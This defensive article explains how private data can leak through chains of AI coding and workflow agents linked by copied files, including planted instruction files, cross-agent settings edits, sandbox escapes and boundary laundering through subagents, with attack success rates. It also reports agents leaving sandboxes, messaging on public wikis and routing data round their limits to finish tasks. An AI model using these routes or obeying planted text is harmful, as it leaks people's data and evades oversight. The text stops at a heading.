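# Preventing data exfiltration when one AI agent can trigger another through copied files

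## How isolated agents can together let data out

Organisations often protect private data by isolating the AI agents that use it, so that an agent that can open customer records has no network connection, and vice versa. But if a file passes from the isolated agent to the connected one, and the connected agent treats part of it as an instruction, private data can become public even though each agent stayed within its own limits.

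An *agent* is a large language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) that acts through tools such as file access, a command line, email or a browser. Such systems run without continuous human intervention, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Their designers instead define *triggers*, conditions that cause an agent to act. The arrival of a file can be a trigger, and quite possibly nobody is watching when it arrives.

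A *sandbox* is an enforced limit on the files, programs and network addresses that an agent can reach. According to the *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a sandbox typically keeps an application from accessing the file system or the network. Agents tend to get looser sandboxes, because without files they have little to work on. In *How we contain Claude across products*, the AI company Anthropic describes a sandbox for its coding agent Claude Code that allows reading, allows writing inside the project's workspace, and blocks network access by default. An agent in such a sandbox cannot send anything out by itself, but it can leave a file in the workspace.

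*Egress* is any way data can leave an environment, permitted or not. *Exfiltration* is the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", according to a NIST definition that OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) reproduces. Private data is exfiltrated when it reaches someone not entitled to it, whether by theft or by accident.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

In *prompt injection*, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this the indirect form, because the attacker puts the instructions in a web page, email or document rather than addressing the agent directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One CV contains hidden text telling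 the model to approve it, and the model may well comply.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programs can now avoid by passing a query and a user's input to the database separately. The database will then never run the input as a command. Language models have no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all become one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it.

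Developers mark the parts of the sequence with tags that record whether a passage came from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on those tags. They trained classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical text inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only how a tag affects the model. In a short conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The average was 83 percent with every tag removed and 85 percent with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. The tags made almost no difference because the models identified reasoning by its style. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send data out, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion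 of style with source was weakest and 70 percent where it was strongest.

The gardening test used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and leading models now resist injection far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A 2 percent success rate is good for a model but still too high for a security boundary, because an attacker who fails can usually try again.

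### The trifecta, confinement and the confused deputy

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that prompt injection becomes dangerous when an agent has three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication. Such an agent can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. Even a request to load an image counts as external communication, because the request can carry data. Willison warns about users who combine too many tools in a single agent, but his reasoning can also apply when the three abilities are split between agents that can trigger one another.

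In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passed the data only to its caller. In one of the plainest leaks Lampson lists, the program writes the data to a file, and the program's owner collects it later. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical. He instead proposed a transitivity rule, under which the customer must also confine any program that a confined program calls, unless the customer trusts it. Lampson counted any transfer of control caused by the confined program as a call, which describes fairly well what happens when a file triggers another agent.

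A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its authority on behalf of a caller who has less. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which to use when writing a file. Hardy's remedy was a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so that users could give the compiler only access they already had. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that they can be fixed as cleanly, arguing that designers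 can limit what a confused model is able to do but cannot remove the confusion.

### Three agents and a copying job

A company might have three agents. Its research agent reads the web and saves notes. Its records agent reads customer records and those notes, writes reports to an output folder, and has no network access. Its publishing agent posts to the company's public site and cannot open the customer records. Every hour, a scheduled job copies the records agent's output folder into the publishing agent's inbox, perhaps because someone once wanted customer totals on the site. The job is an ordinary script with no model in it, and it copies every file in the folder.

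| | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | No | Yes: web pages | Yes: web requests |
| Records agent | Yes: customer records | Yes: notes taken from the web | No |
| Publishing agent | No | Yes: inbox files that may repeat web text | Yes: public posts |
| All three, joined by the notes and the hourly job | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single agent has the whole trifecta, so a reviewer who approved the agents one at a time could reasonably have passed each of them. But the rows for single agents show only what each agent has permission to do. The publishing agent has a "No" under private data, yet once the hourly job delivers a file containing customer details, the agent holds data it had no permission to open. Defending each agent against prompt injection is not necessarily enough either, because Peters-Gill and colleagues show that agents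 that are secure individually can be insecure together.

A leak might start when someone puts up a web page containing an instruction for any agent that reads it. The research agent saves the text in its notes. The records agent reads the notes, mistakes the instruction for part of its task, and writes a file with customer details and a request to publish them. The copying job copies the file within the hour, and the publishing agent reads the request and posts the details.

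A *handoff* occurs whenever one agent or program passes a file or message to another. A handoff is also a *hop* if it causes the receiving agent to do what the sender, or whoever controls the sender, wants. The leak above needs two hops, one when the records agent follows instructions in the notes and one when the publishing agent follows instructions in the copied file. The script between them only copies files and does not follow instructions in them.

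Very little in this would look like a break-in, because the records agent never used the network and the publishing agent never opened the records. Lampson had already observed that a program that leaks data generally leaves no indication, unlike one that does its job badly, which leaves evidence in its output. Anthropic similarly observes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the request is logged as successful and authorised.

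### The data and the instruction

Customer details appear on the site only if the publishing agent receives both the details and an instruction to post them. In the leak above, both arrived in one file, but they could also arrive in separate files at different times. Blocking either one keeps the details off the site. The agent may still post something it shouldn't if only the instruction gets through, and the details will still be in an inbox where they don't belong if only the data does.

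In that last case, the details stay in the inbox only if the publishing agent has no standing instruction to post what it finds there. If its owner has told it to publish every new report, that instruction is already on the public side of the gap, and the only defence left before the agent acts is to keep the data from crossing.

Data is also easier to stop than instructions, at least in principle, because ordinary software can refuse to copy a folder without relying on how a model interprets text. Anthropic gives the example of passwords and keys, which nothing inside the sandbox can send out if they never enter it. But somebody wanted the hourly copy for a reason, and refusing it outright also keeps the harmless totals off the site.

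To stop an instruction, a defender must first recognise it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) presents separating instructions from data as a research problem and leaves open whether anyone can fully achieve it. Even perfect separation would not prevent every attack, because false data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instruction, for instance by supplying a wrong value to one of its tools. Suppose a web page falsely states that certain customers have agreed to appear in a public testimonial, and the research agent notes this down as fact. The records agent, whose owner has asked for material for the site, could then include those customers' details while obeying only its owner.

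### Attack, shortcut and mistake

Anthropic sorts the security risks of its agents into misuse by users (malicious or careless), misbehaviour by the model, and attack from outside. For leaks along a chain of agents, it helps to sort instead by whether any person or agent was trying to get data out.

In an attack, an outsider who wants the data supplies the text that starts the chain, and that text need not come through the web. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee and persuaded them to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but contained a request to send credentials out. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the agent's own user, so its origin gave no reason for suspicion. A publishing agent that trusts the records agent is in much the same position, and Anthropic expects similar problems in systems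 where agents trust each other's output more than raw text from a tool.

An agent can also open this route without an attacker, while pursuing the task its owner set. Suppose the records agent needs an address checked online. It has no network access, but it has learned that files in its output folder reach an agent that has it, so it writes a request there and includes the customer's file for context. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the general pattern with an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. Anthropic has seen its own models leave a sandbox to complete a task. In 2026, OpenAI agents whose tasks called only for searching the web exchanged messages on public wiki pages, according to Reuters (*OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026) and Mowshowitz (*OpenAI and the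 Wiki Incident*, 2026). More capable models make fewer plain errors but may take such shortcuts more often. Anthropic finds them better at reaching a goal in ways that nobody thought to forbid. Screening web pages for hidden instructions does not stop a leak that the records agent starts on its own.

Data can also get out by mistake, without anyone planning it. Suppose the records agent saves a working copy with names in it when it should have saved only totals. The hourly job copies the file, and the publishing agent posts it because it has orders to post new reports. The Australian Signals Directorate calls misread intentions a common risk where a task is ambiguous, and "put the report in the output folder" is ambiguous if two versions of the report exist. A filter for prompt injection would correctly let this file through, because it contains no injection. A check for customer details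 between the output folder and the inbox would stop it. The same check would also stop the attacker's file and the records agent's request for help, provided that it recognises customer details in whatever form they arrive.

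## How a copied file sets another agent to work

The hourly job copies every file into the publishing agent's inbox. Copying a file doesn't leak data by itself. A program still has to read the file and act on it, and which program does so depends on the file's name, format and folder. The publishing agent might open a report only when its task calls for one. But if it starts a session in the inbox and finds a file called AGENTS.md there, it may load that file as instructions before it does anything else.

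Files can trigger their readers in at least six ways:

| Trigger | Who writes the file | What reads it | What authority the reader adds | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Anyone who can save to the folder, sometimes a website | An agent starting in that folder | The user's files and command line | The file itself |
| Settings that name tools or commands | Another agent in the same project | The agent that the settings govern, at its next start | Extra tools, or commands without approval | Changed settings |
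| Project file that programs execute | An agent inside a sandbox | An editor, Git or a Python tool outside the sandbox | The user's whole account | A changed project file, usually with no record of what ran it |
| Watched folder, queue, schedule or build cache | Any job that shares it | A later job | The later job's credentials | Job logs, perhaps with an odd failure |
| Ordinary document | Anyone whose text the agent reads | An agent doing its task | The agent's own tools, or those of an agent it passes the text to | A record of the conversation, if the system keeps one |
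| Saved memory | The agent itself, copying what it has read | Later sessions of the same agent | More weight as an instruction, often in more projects | A line in a memory file, without its source |

In nearly every row the reader can do something that the writer cannot, which makes the reader a possible confused deputy.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

An *instruction file* is a file that an agent loads and obeys automatically. Developers put one in a project's folder to tell coding agents how to build and test the software. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and several others look for a file named AGENTS.md, while Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md where no CLAUDE.md exists. A single planted AGENTS.md can therefore now reach both Codex and Claude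 Code.

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, describes in *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) how its software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The agent had started its session in the customer's Downloads folder, where a planted AGENTS.md file contained the instruction to install the package. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that the file was 13 kilobytes. Most of it looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, so a person skimming it would probably have missed the instruction.

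Nobody knows how the customer's file got into Downloads. A web page can save a file there without a click, and can choose its name and contents. Forever Security demonstrated this route but could not establish that the customer's file arrived that way. The security engineer Marc David points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) that browsers handle such downloads differently. In a test by the news site BleepingComputer, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they show a download notice, while Brave asked first.

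Forever Security then tested the planted file on Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90 percent of attempts. Claude Code was harder to fool, but a different file that the researchers wrote led it to send its user's login token to their server about half the time. The two files contained different instructions, so the rates can't be used to rank the agents, but either would be high enough to be useful to an attacker.

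A website can normally write only to the Downloads folder on a visitor's computer, but an agent that reads a file there can run commands as the user. Operating systems make people approve a downloaded program before it runs, but they have no such check for text files. Codex ignores instruction files in untrusted folders, but Markovic explains that a single earlier session in Downloads is enough to make that folder trusted. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads, based on its own count, which Marc David could not check.

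The company thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch here, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That may be too generous, since an agent could treat a folder writable from the web differently from a project its user created.

Forever Security could trace the order because the planted file stayed where it was. A successful attack would also have left a trace in Codex's settings, which Codex changed in the tests before it installed anything. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so Codex would have run the attacker's command in every later session, whichever project the user opened.

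### Settings that one agent writes for another

A settings file can list the tools that an agent loads and the commands that it may run without asking for permission. The *harness*, the ordinary software that surrounds the model and assembles its input, applies these settings when the agent starts, so they take effect without the model having to follow any instruction in the file.

Developers often use more than one coding agent on the same project, for instance to get a second opinion. In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, published on Embrace The Red in September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could lead GitHub Copilot to add a malicious source of tools to Claude Code's settings. When the developer next used Claude Code, it picked up the change and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then alter Copilot's settings. Some vendors had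 already begun to ask for approval before an agent overwrote its own settings, but agents could still create and change many other files. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix.

Six months later, *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that the route still worked in tests of Claude Code and Codex on Linux. Both agents now usually refused obvious requests to weaken their own settings, but each would weaken the other's if it saw only that request. When one file contained both requests, both agents recognised the scheme and refused.

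Kaplan gives two reasons. First, the refusals depend on the model recognising that a file matters for security, and a model that recognises its own settings file may not recognise another product's. Second, the sandbox often makes an agent's own settings read-only but leaves the rest of the project writable, including the other agent's settings. Both products can keep security settings outside the project, but someone has to set this up separately for each agent.

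Both agents in Kaplan's experiment would have passed a test that checked only whether each agent refused to weaken its own settings. An assessor who saw both refusals might wrongly conclude that the settings were safe.

Until the second agent starts, the only sign of trouble is a changed file. Kaplan compares this with PowerShell, a Windows command line that runs a profile script whenever it opens. If an administrator opens it, the script runs with an administrator's rights, no matter who last edited it. A second agent can be useful to an attacker without having a more powerful user account, because it may ask for approval less often than the first or run on a server with broader access.

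### Project files that ordinary programs run

Some files take effect without any model reading them. Code editors run tasks defined in a project's files. Git, which records versions of a project, can start helper programs listed in its configuration. Python tools look in the project for an interpreter, the program that runs Python code, and may start whichever one they find.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises a series on such cases that the security company Pillar published in July 2026. The series contains seven findings in four coding products: the editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it, so the agent did not have to break its sandbox.

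| Product | The way out | Failure mode | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An altered Python environment, which an editor extension ran | Project settings that are really code | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git data under a name that the sandbox's rules missed | Project settings that are really code | Fixed |
| Cursor | Commands in a settings folder named for Claude | Project settings that are really code | Fixed |
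| Antigravity | An editor task file | Project settings that are really code | Valid, but severity lowered |
| Antigravity | Operating-system features that the sandbox forgot to block | A list of forbidden things that is never complete | Valid, but severity lowered |
| Codex | A Git command that looked read-only | Approval by a command's name, whatever its arguments | Fixed, with a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker, a service that runs other software | A powerful local service outside the sandbox | Fixed |

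Four of the seven cases depend on a file that the agent writes and another program executes. In those four, better resistance to prompt injection could stop the agent from writing the file, but it could not stop the other program from executing it, because no model is involved at that step. In the Claude folder case, Cursor ran commands from a folder named for another company's product, so a list of dangerous files that matches each agent only with its own settings would have missed it.

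Google classed both Antigravity findings as valid but hard to exploit, since an attacker would need to trick the user or get them to trust a poisoned project. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned project is the everyday risk that coding agents bring. Pillar's argument seems stronger where agents exchange files. If a company's own scheduled job delivers the project every hour, its staff have probably already trusted the folder, so an attacker would not need to trick them.

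These cases also leave little evidence for an investigator. Cohen and colleagues note that on a developer's computer, the second program may pick up a file microseconds after the agent writes it, with no network traffic and in the same user's session. The agent's log would show a permitted write to a project file, and the program that ran the file often keeps no record of who wrote it.

### A build cache shared by two jobs

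With watched folders, queues, schedules and caches, the writer leaves something in a shared place and the reader later takes whatever it finds there. In 2026 this arrangement exposed the release system of Cline, an open-source coding agent.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the developers set up an agent running Claude in December 2025 to sort problem reports on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. Any GitHub user could start the agent by filing a report, and the agent could run shell commands. It had no credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared a build cache, a store of downloaded packages that later jobs can reuse, with a nightly release job that did have those credentials. Willison (2026) notes that both jobs stored their packages under the same name. Someone who took control of the agent could put altered packages in the cache for the release job to run.

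The researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until 9 February, when he made it public in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). Cline then removed the agent within half an hour and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public library through which it distributes its command-line program, so the exposed token stayed active.

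On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated agent. Users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the eight or so hours it was available, according to Likhith (2026). The damage was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no other change to the package and no theft of user data, but the same token could have been used to publish something much more harmful.

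Cline confirms both the route through the cache and the unauthorised release. The link between them is less certain because, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out, nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. The evidence favours the cache as the source. Khan found that the nightly job had unusual failures of the kind a poisoned cache produces between 31 January and 3 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) lists test reports that a suspicious account opened and closed on 31 January, which would fit an attempt to control the sorting agent.

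Someone reviewing the sorting agent's permissions would have thought it fairly harmless, because it could read the code and write on problem reports but could not change the code or publish anything. The reader was an ordinary job with no model in it, much like the hourly job that serves the publishing agent.

A watched folder can trigger an agent much sooner than a nightly job can. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code and OpenClaw all monitor folders for *skills*, short instruction files for particular tasks. When a new skill appears in one of those folders, the agent loads it immediately, even mid-session.

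### Documents and messages that agents obey

An ordinary document has no special name and no program executes it, so it becomes a trigger only if the agent that reads it follows its text. Leading models now seldom do so when the text is plainly harmful. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make six coding agents carry out 13 harmful goals, such as sending out a secret key or deleting a database. They first placed the instructions in an ordinary project file and allowed ten attempts with each of three attack methods. Three of the six agents carried out none of the goals.

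The researchers then arranged for each agent to pass the task to a *subagent*, a second agent that the first one starts to do part of its work. The harness presents a task of this kind to the subagent as a message from the user. All 13 goals now succeeded on all six agents:

| Agent and model | Goals reached from an ordinary file | Goals reached through a subagent | Success per attempt through a subagent |
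|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

Most failed attacks stopped before the task reached the subagent. Once the task arrived as a user's message, these agents carried it out at least 96 percent of the time. Attacks on Claude Code, the most resistant of the six, succeeded about once in every three attempts, and all the failures occurred before the handoff.

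In one test, GPT-5.5 read a request to start a server that would accept commands from outside, identified the danger and refused. When another agent passed on the same request, GPT-5.5 started the server. This is *boundary laundering*, in which untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction because it passes from one agent to another.

That result seems to conflict with what Ye and colleagues found, which is that tags marking a text's source made almost no difference to a model. But they changed only the tags, and they used a small model. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the subagent also started with a fresh conversation and received a short, direct task without the file it came from. Some of the effect may come from that missing context rather than from the "user" tag. The practical result is the same either way, because a real handoff between agents changes both the tag and the context.

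A lower figure comes from Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, who report that injection through messages between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time. They built a system of six agents for analysing financial documents and counted an attack as successful if the target did something outside its permitted role. The 31 percent is an average over four methods:

- 36 percent for instructions inside an agent's answer
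- 34 percent for messages formatted to resemble system messages
- 28 percent for long messages that crowd out the receiver's own instructions
- 26 percent for requests that send work to the wrong agent

The study's design limits what we can conclude from the reported rate. Paul and Nandy ran every method on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported only the highest of the three results, so the average for any one model could be lower. They prepared 50 attack texts for each method and revised those that failed in early rounds, which raises the rate. An attacker who kept adapting to the target might still do better. The models are also about two years old, so the rate should not serve as an estimate for a system built today.

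The two studies differ on which source is more dangerous. In Paul and Nandy's system, attacks succeeded 43 percent of the time through text from outside tools and 31 percent through text from other agents. In He and colleagues' study, attacks mostly failed when the text came from a file and nearly always worked when it came from another agent. Training has probably made newer models less likely to follow instructions in tool results, so attackers gain more by making the same text look like a request. If so, further training against injected documents will not protect the publishing agent much as long as its harness presents the records agent's messages as the user's.

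### Memory that outlasts its source

Many agents keep notes in memory files, which they load again in later sessions. If an agent copies a sentence from a web page into its memory file, it can later read that sentence as an instruction.

Li and colleagues describe each source of an agent's input by its content, role and scope. The role sets how much weight the model should give the text. OpenAI's system ranks system messages highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages, then tool output. The scope is how widely the text applies, whether to one session, one project or all of a user's projects. *Context privilege escalation* occurs when an attacker's text moves from one source to another with a higher role or a wider scope. Text on a web page that an agent reads through a tool has the lowest role and applies to one session. The same text in a memory file may later carry a user's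 authority in every project.

The researchers examined 12 agents and confirmed 282 sources of input, of which 183 entered at the system level. They then listed 1,761 paths by which text could move to a source with a higher role or wider scope, and tested each in two rounds. In the first round, the agent read an instruction in the lower source to save some text in the higher one. The researchers then deleted the original instruction. In the second round, they restarted the agent with an unrelated job, such as summarising the project, and checked whether it followed the saved text.

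One agent followed the saved text on 1,034 paths with GPT-5.5 and 1,028 with GPT-5.4 mini, between 58 and 59 percent in each case. Claude Code followed it on 61 percent of its 51 paths with Opus 4.6 and on 78 percent with Sonnet 4.6. Gemini CLI followed it on 64 percent of 102 paths with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The saved text asked only for something harmless, such as adding a tag to the reply, so these rates measure how often an instruction survives and takes effect. A model might well refuse a harmful instruction, but the tests used a simple template, and a skilled attacker could probably make more of the paths work. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and newer versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline reduce the risk.

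### What copying changes

An ordinary copy reproduces a file's contents but not the record of who supplied them. Labels that travel with the data could preserve that record, but a plain copying job drops them. Losing it can mislead a safeguard as well as an agent. Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code can each use a second model to review risky actions before they happen. When a subagent in the test by He and colleagues asked to start the dangerous server, Codex's reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but allowed it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had approved nothing, but the reviewer had seen the first agent's message under the user's name and could not tell that the user hadn't written it.

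Copying also gives a file a new location, and agents treat location as a sign of trust. According to Li and colleagues, Codex and Claude Code load project instructions as user input, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode and several other agents load the same instructions as system instructions. A job that copies an instruction file from one agent's folder to another's can therefore raise the file's authority without changing its text. People similarly trust a folder because they have worked in it before, and then extend that trust to files that arrived later.

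Finally, a copied task can run later. He et al. had agents store harmful tasks in a schedule, and the harness later delivered those tasks as user messages. All 13 attack goals succeeded in every scheduling system they tested in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The delay makes such an attack harder to trace, because the session where the damage occurs may contain no sign of the document that started it. Claude Code also omitted the scheduled task from its reviewing model's input.

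Shutting down the agent that wrote a file doesn't stop copies that have already left it. Cline removed its sorting agent on 9 February, and the unauthorised release came eight days later. Similarly, if a company shuts down its records agent at noon, a file the agent wrote earlier can still reach the publishing agent's inbox at one o'clock, and any instruction the publishing agent has already saved stays in its memory.

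## Mapping the routes from private data to the outside

The company could map what each agent can read and write, then search the map to find the route from its customer records to its public site before anything leaks. It could do this without attacking anything or running a model.

### Drawing the map

The map starts as a list of every agent, every store (folders, databases, queues, caches, memory files), every job that copies data between stores, every trigger and every exit. Permissions are a better guide than documentation, because an attacker can use a permission that everyone else has forgotten. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking what each agent can write, which programs read those writes, which of those programs run code outside the agent's restrictions, and which local services the agent can reach. Reviewing the agent's own configuration won't answer most of these questions.

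The next step is to draw two kinds of arrow between the items. A data arrow means that data can move from the first item to the second, and an influence arrow means that the first item can change what the second one does. A file that an agent reads usually has both kinds of arrow pointing to that agent. But an agent that can restart another agent, or edit its schedule, can influence it without sending it any data.

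The last step is to mark the private sources, the untrusted sources and the exits. In the three-agent company, the customer records, which we assume staff type in, are private, web pages are untrusted, and the exits are the public site and the research agent's web requests.

```
web pages → research agent → notes → records agent → output folder → inbox → publishing agent ⇒ public site
                  ⇓                        ⇑
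            web requests           customer records

→ data and influence     ⇒ data only
```

The hourly job is the arrow from the output folder to the inbox.

### Searching for a route

An attacker needs a data route from a private source to an exit. The attacker also needs influence over every agent on that route that would not otherwise pass the data on. An agent with standing orders to publish each new report needs no persuading, and neither does a script that copies everything. The search looks like this:

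```
INFLUENCED = everything that influence arrows lead to from an untrusted source

for each private source S:
    FORWARDERS = agents that would pass on data from S in their normal work
    MAP = the data arrows, leaving out any agent in neither INFLUENCED nor FORWARDERS
    for each exit E that data from S can still reach in MAP:
        report the shortest route from S to E
```

The search assumes that any agent that reads untrusted text may obey it and repeat it to others. This is pessimistic for a good model, but whether an agent obeys depends on the model and the wording, and the map should stay valid when either changes.

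In the example, influence spreads from web pages to all three agents, so the search includes them all. If the publishing agent posts only what it is asked to post, there are no forwarders, and the search finds one route, from customer records through the records agent, output folder, inbox and publishing agent to the public site. It finds no route to the other exit because no data arrow leads from the records agent back to the research agent.

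To find out which arrows matter, the company can delete one, repeat the search, and put it back. Eight of the nine arrows break the attack when removed:

| Arrow removed | Work lost | Can customer data still get out by mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages → research agent | All web research | Yes |
| Research agent → notes | Saved research | Yes |
| Notes → records agent | Reports that draw on web research | Yes |
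| Customer records → records agent | All reports about customers | No |
| Records agent → output folder | Delivery of any report | No |
| Output folder → inbox (the hourly job) | Automatic supply of totals to the site | No |
| Inbox → publishing agent | Posts based on files | No |
| Publishing agent → public site | Posting without a person | No |

Removing any of the first three arrows keeps the attacker's text away from the records agent but leaves the data route in place. The records agent could still save the wrong file or put customer details in a request for help. A second search that covers every agent will find such routes, and it is worth running even when the first finds nothing.

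The hourly job looks like the easiest arrow to remove, since a person could type in a few totals, but a small change to the map can make removing it insufficient. Suppose the records agent has permission to write in the notes folder, though its task never requires it, and the research agent rereads its notes. This creates a second route, from the records agent through the notes to the research agent and out in a web request, which stays open if the hourly job is removed. Four of the eight arrows would each still stop both attacks if removed: the three that bring web text to the records agent, and the one that brings it customer records.

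Suppose customers can also fill in a comment field in their own records. The private source is then also untrusted, so keeping web text away from the records agent no longer helps. The only arrow whose removal would close both routes by itself runs from the customer records to the records agent, and the agent can't do its work without those records. The company would do better to remove the two arrows for the hourly job and the unused write permission.

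### How quickly handoffs multiply

A chain of three agents is easy to check by eye, but many companies give their agents one shared folder that every agent can read and write. Each of *n* agents can then leave a file for each of the other *n* − 1, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) possible handoffs, or 20 for five agents and 380 for twenty.

The number of routes grows even faster, because a file can pass through several agents. Between two given agents in a group of five, there are 16 routes that visit no agent twice. In a group of twenty, there are about 17 quadrillion, too many for anyone to review one at a time, and testing a sample would prove very little.

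If the map shows the shared folder as its own item, each agent needs only one arrow to it and one from it. Twenty agents then need 40 arrows, rather than one for each of the 380 possible handoffs between them. A program can find everything reachable from a given source by following each arrow once. The 380 handoffs are still a problem for whoever has to approve or monitor them, which is a good reason to split up the folder.

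### Low odds at each hop

A map shows that a route exists but not how likely an attack is to get through. A long route can still be a risk, even though the attack has to succeed at every hop. Paul and Nandy measured a success rate close to 30 percent per hop between agents running older models. At 30 percent per hop, an attack that needs three hops has a 2.7 percent chance of succeeding on one attempt (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), if the hops are independent.

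An attacker who can put up one web page can put up a hundred. The chance that all of them fail is 0.973^100, or about 6 percent, so at least one succeeds about 94 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success passes 50 percent at the 26th attempt. Adding a fourth hop with the same 30 percent chance lowers the chance of success over 100 attempts only to 56 percent.

These figures assume that the hops are independent of each other and that the attempts are too. The hops are probably not independent if all the agents run the same model, because wording that fools one is likely to fool the next. In the extreme case, an attack that passes the first hop passes all of them, so a single attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time and ten attempts would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. The later hops may also be easier than the first, since He and colleagues found that agents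 almost always carried out a harmful task once it reached them as a user's message.

Dependence between attempts can help the defender. Suppose the attack always succeeds against 2.7 percent of companies and never against the rest. The average success rate is still 2.7 percent, but at any one company the hundredth attempt will have the same result as the first. Failed attempts may also alert somebody. But an attacker who can see why an attempt failed will improve the next one. So 94 percent shouldn't be read as a forecast, but a low success rate in a single test is a poor reason to leave a route open.

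### The cascade problem

A version of this problem arose in military computer security in the 1980s. The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and officials approved each computer to handle a range of these levels. Computers approved for a wider range had to be harder to break into. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) describes two such computers joined by a link that carries only Secret information. System A holds Top Secret and Secret information, and System B holds Secret and Confidential information.

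An attacker who defeats System A's protections can relabel a Top Secret file as Secret, and the file then crosses the link legitimately. If the attacker also defeats System B, the file can come out as Confidential. In this *cascade problem*, the connected systems can lower a file's classification by two levels, although officials had accepted only the risk of a one-level drop on each computer.

Checking each connection separately does not reveal the route. Under the government's rule, a computer could send information only to a neighbour approved for that information's level or a higher one, and both computers obeyed. The National Computer Security Center concluded that someone had to look at the approved ranges across the whole network. The records agent and the publishing agent also need to be reviewed together, because each passes its own review.

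*Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* (Abrams, Child and colleagues, 1990) describes an attacker who has to install malicious software on both computers. The attack is easier with agents in this respect, because one text file can carry the instructions for every hop.

#### Detecting a cascade

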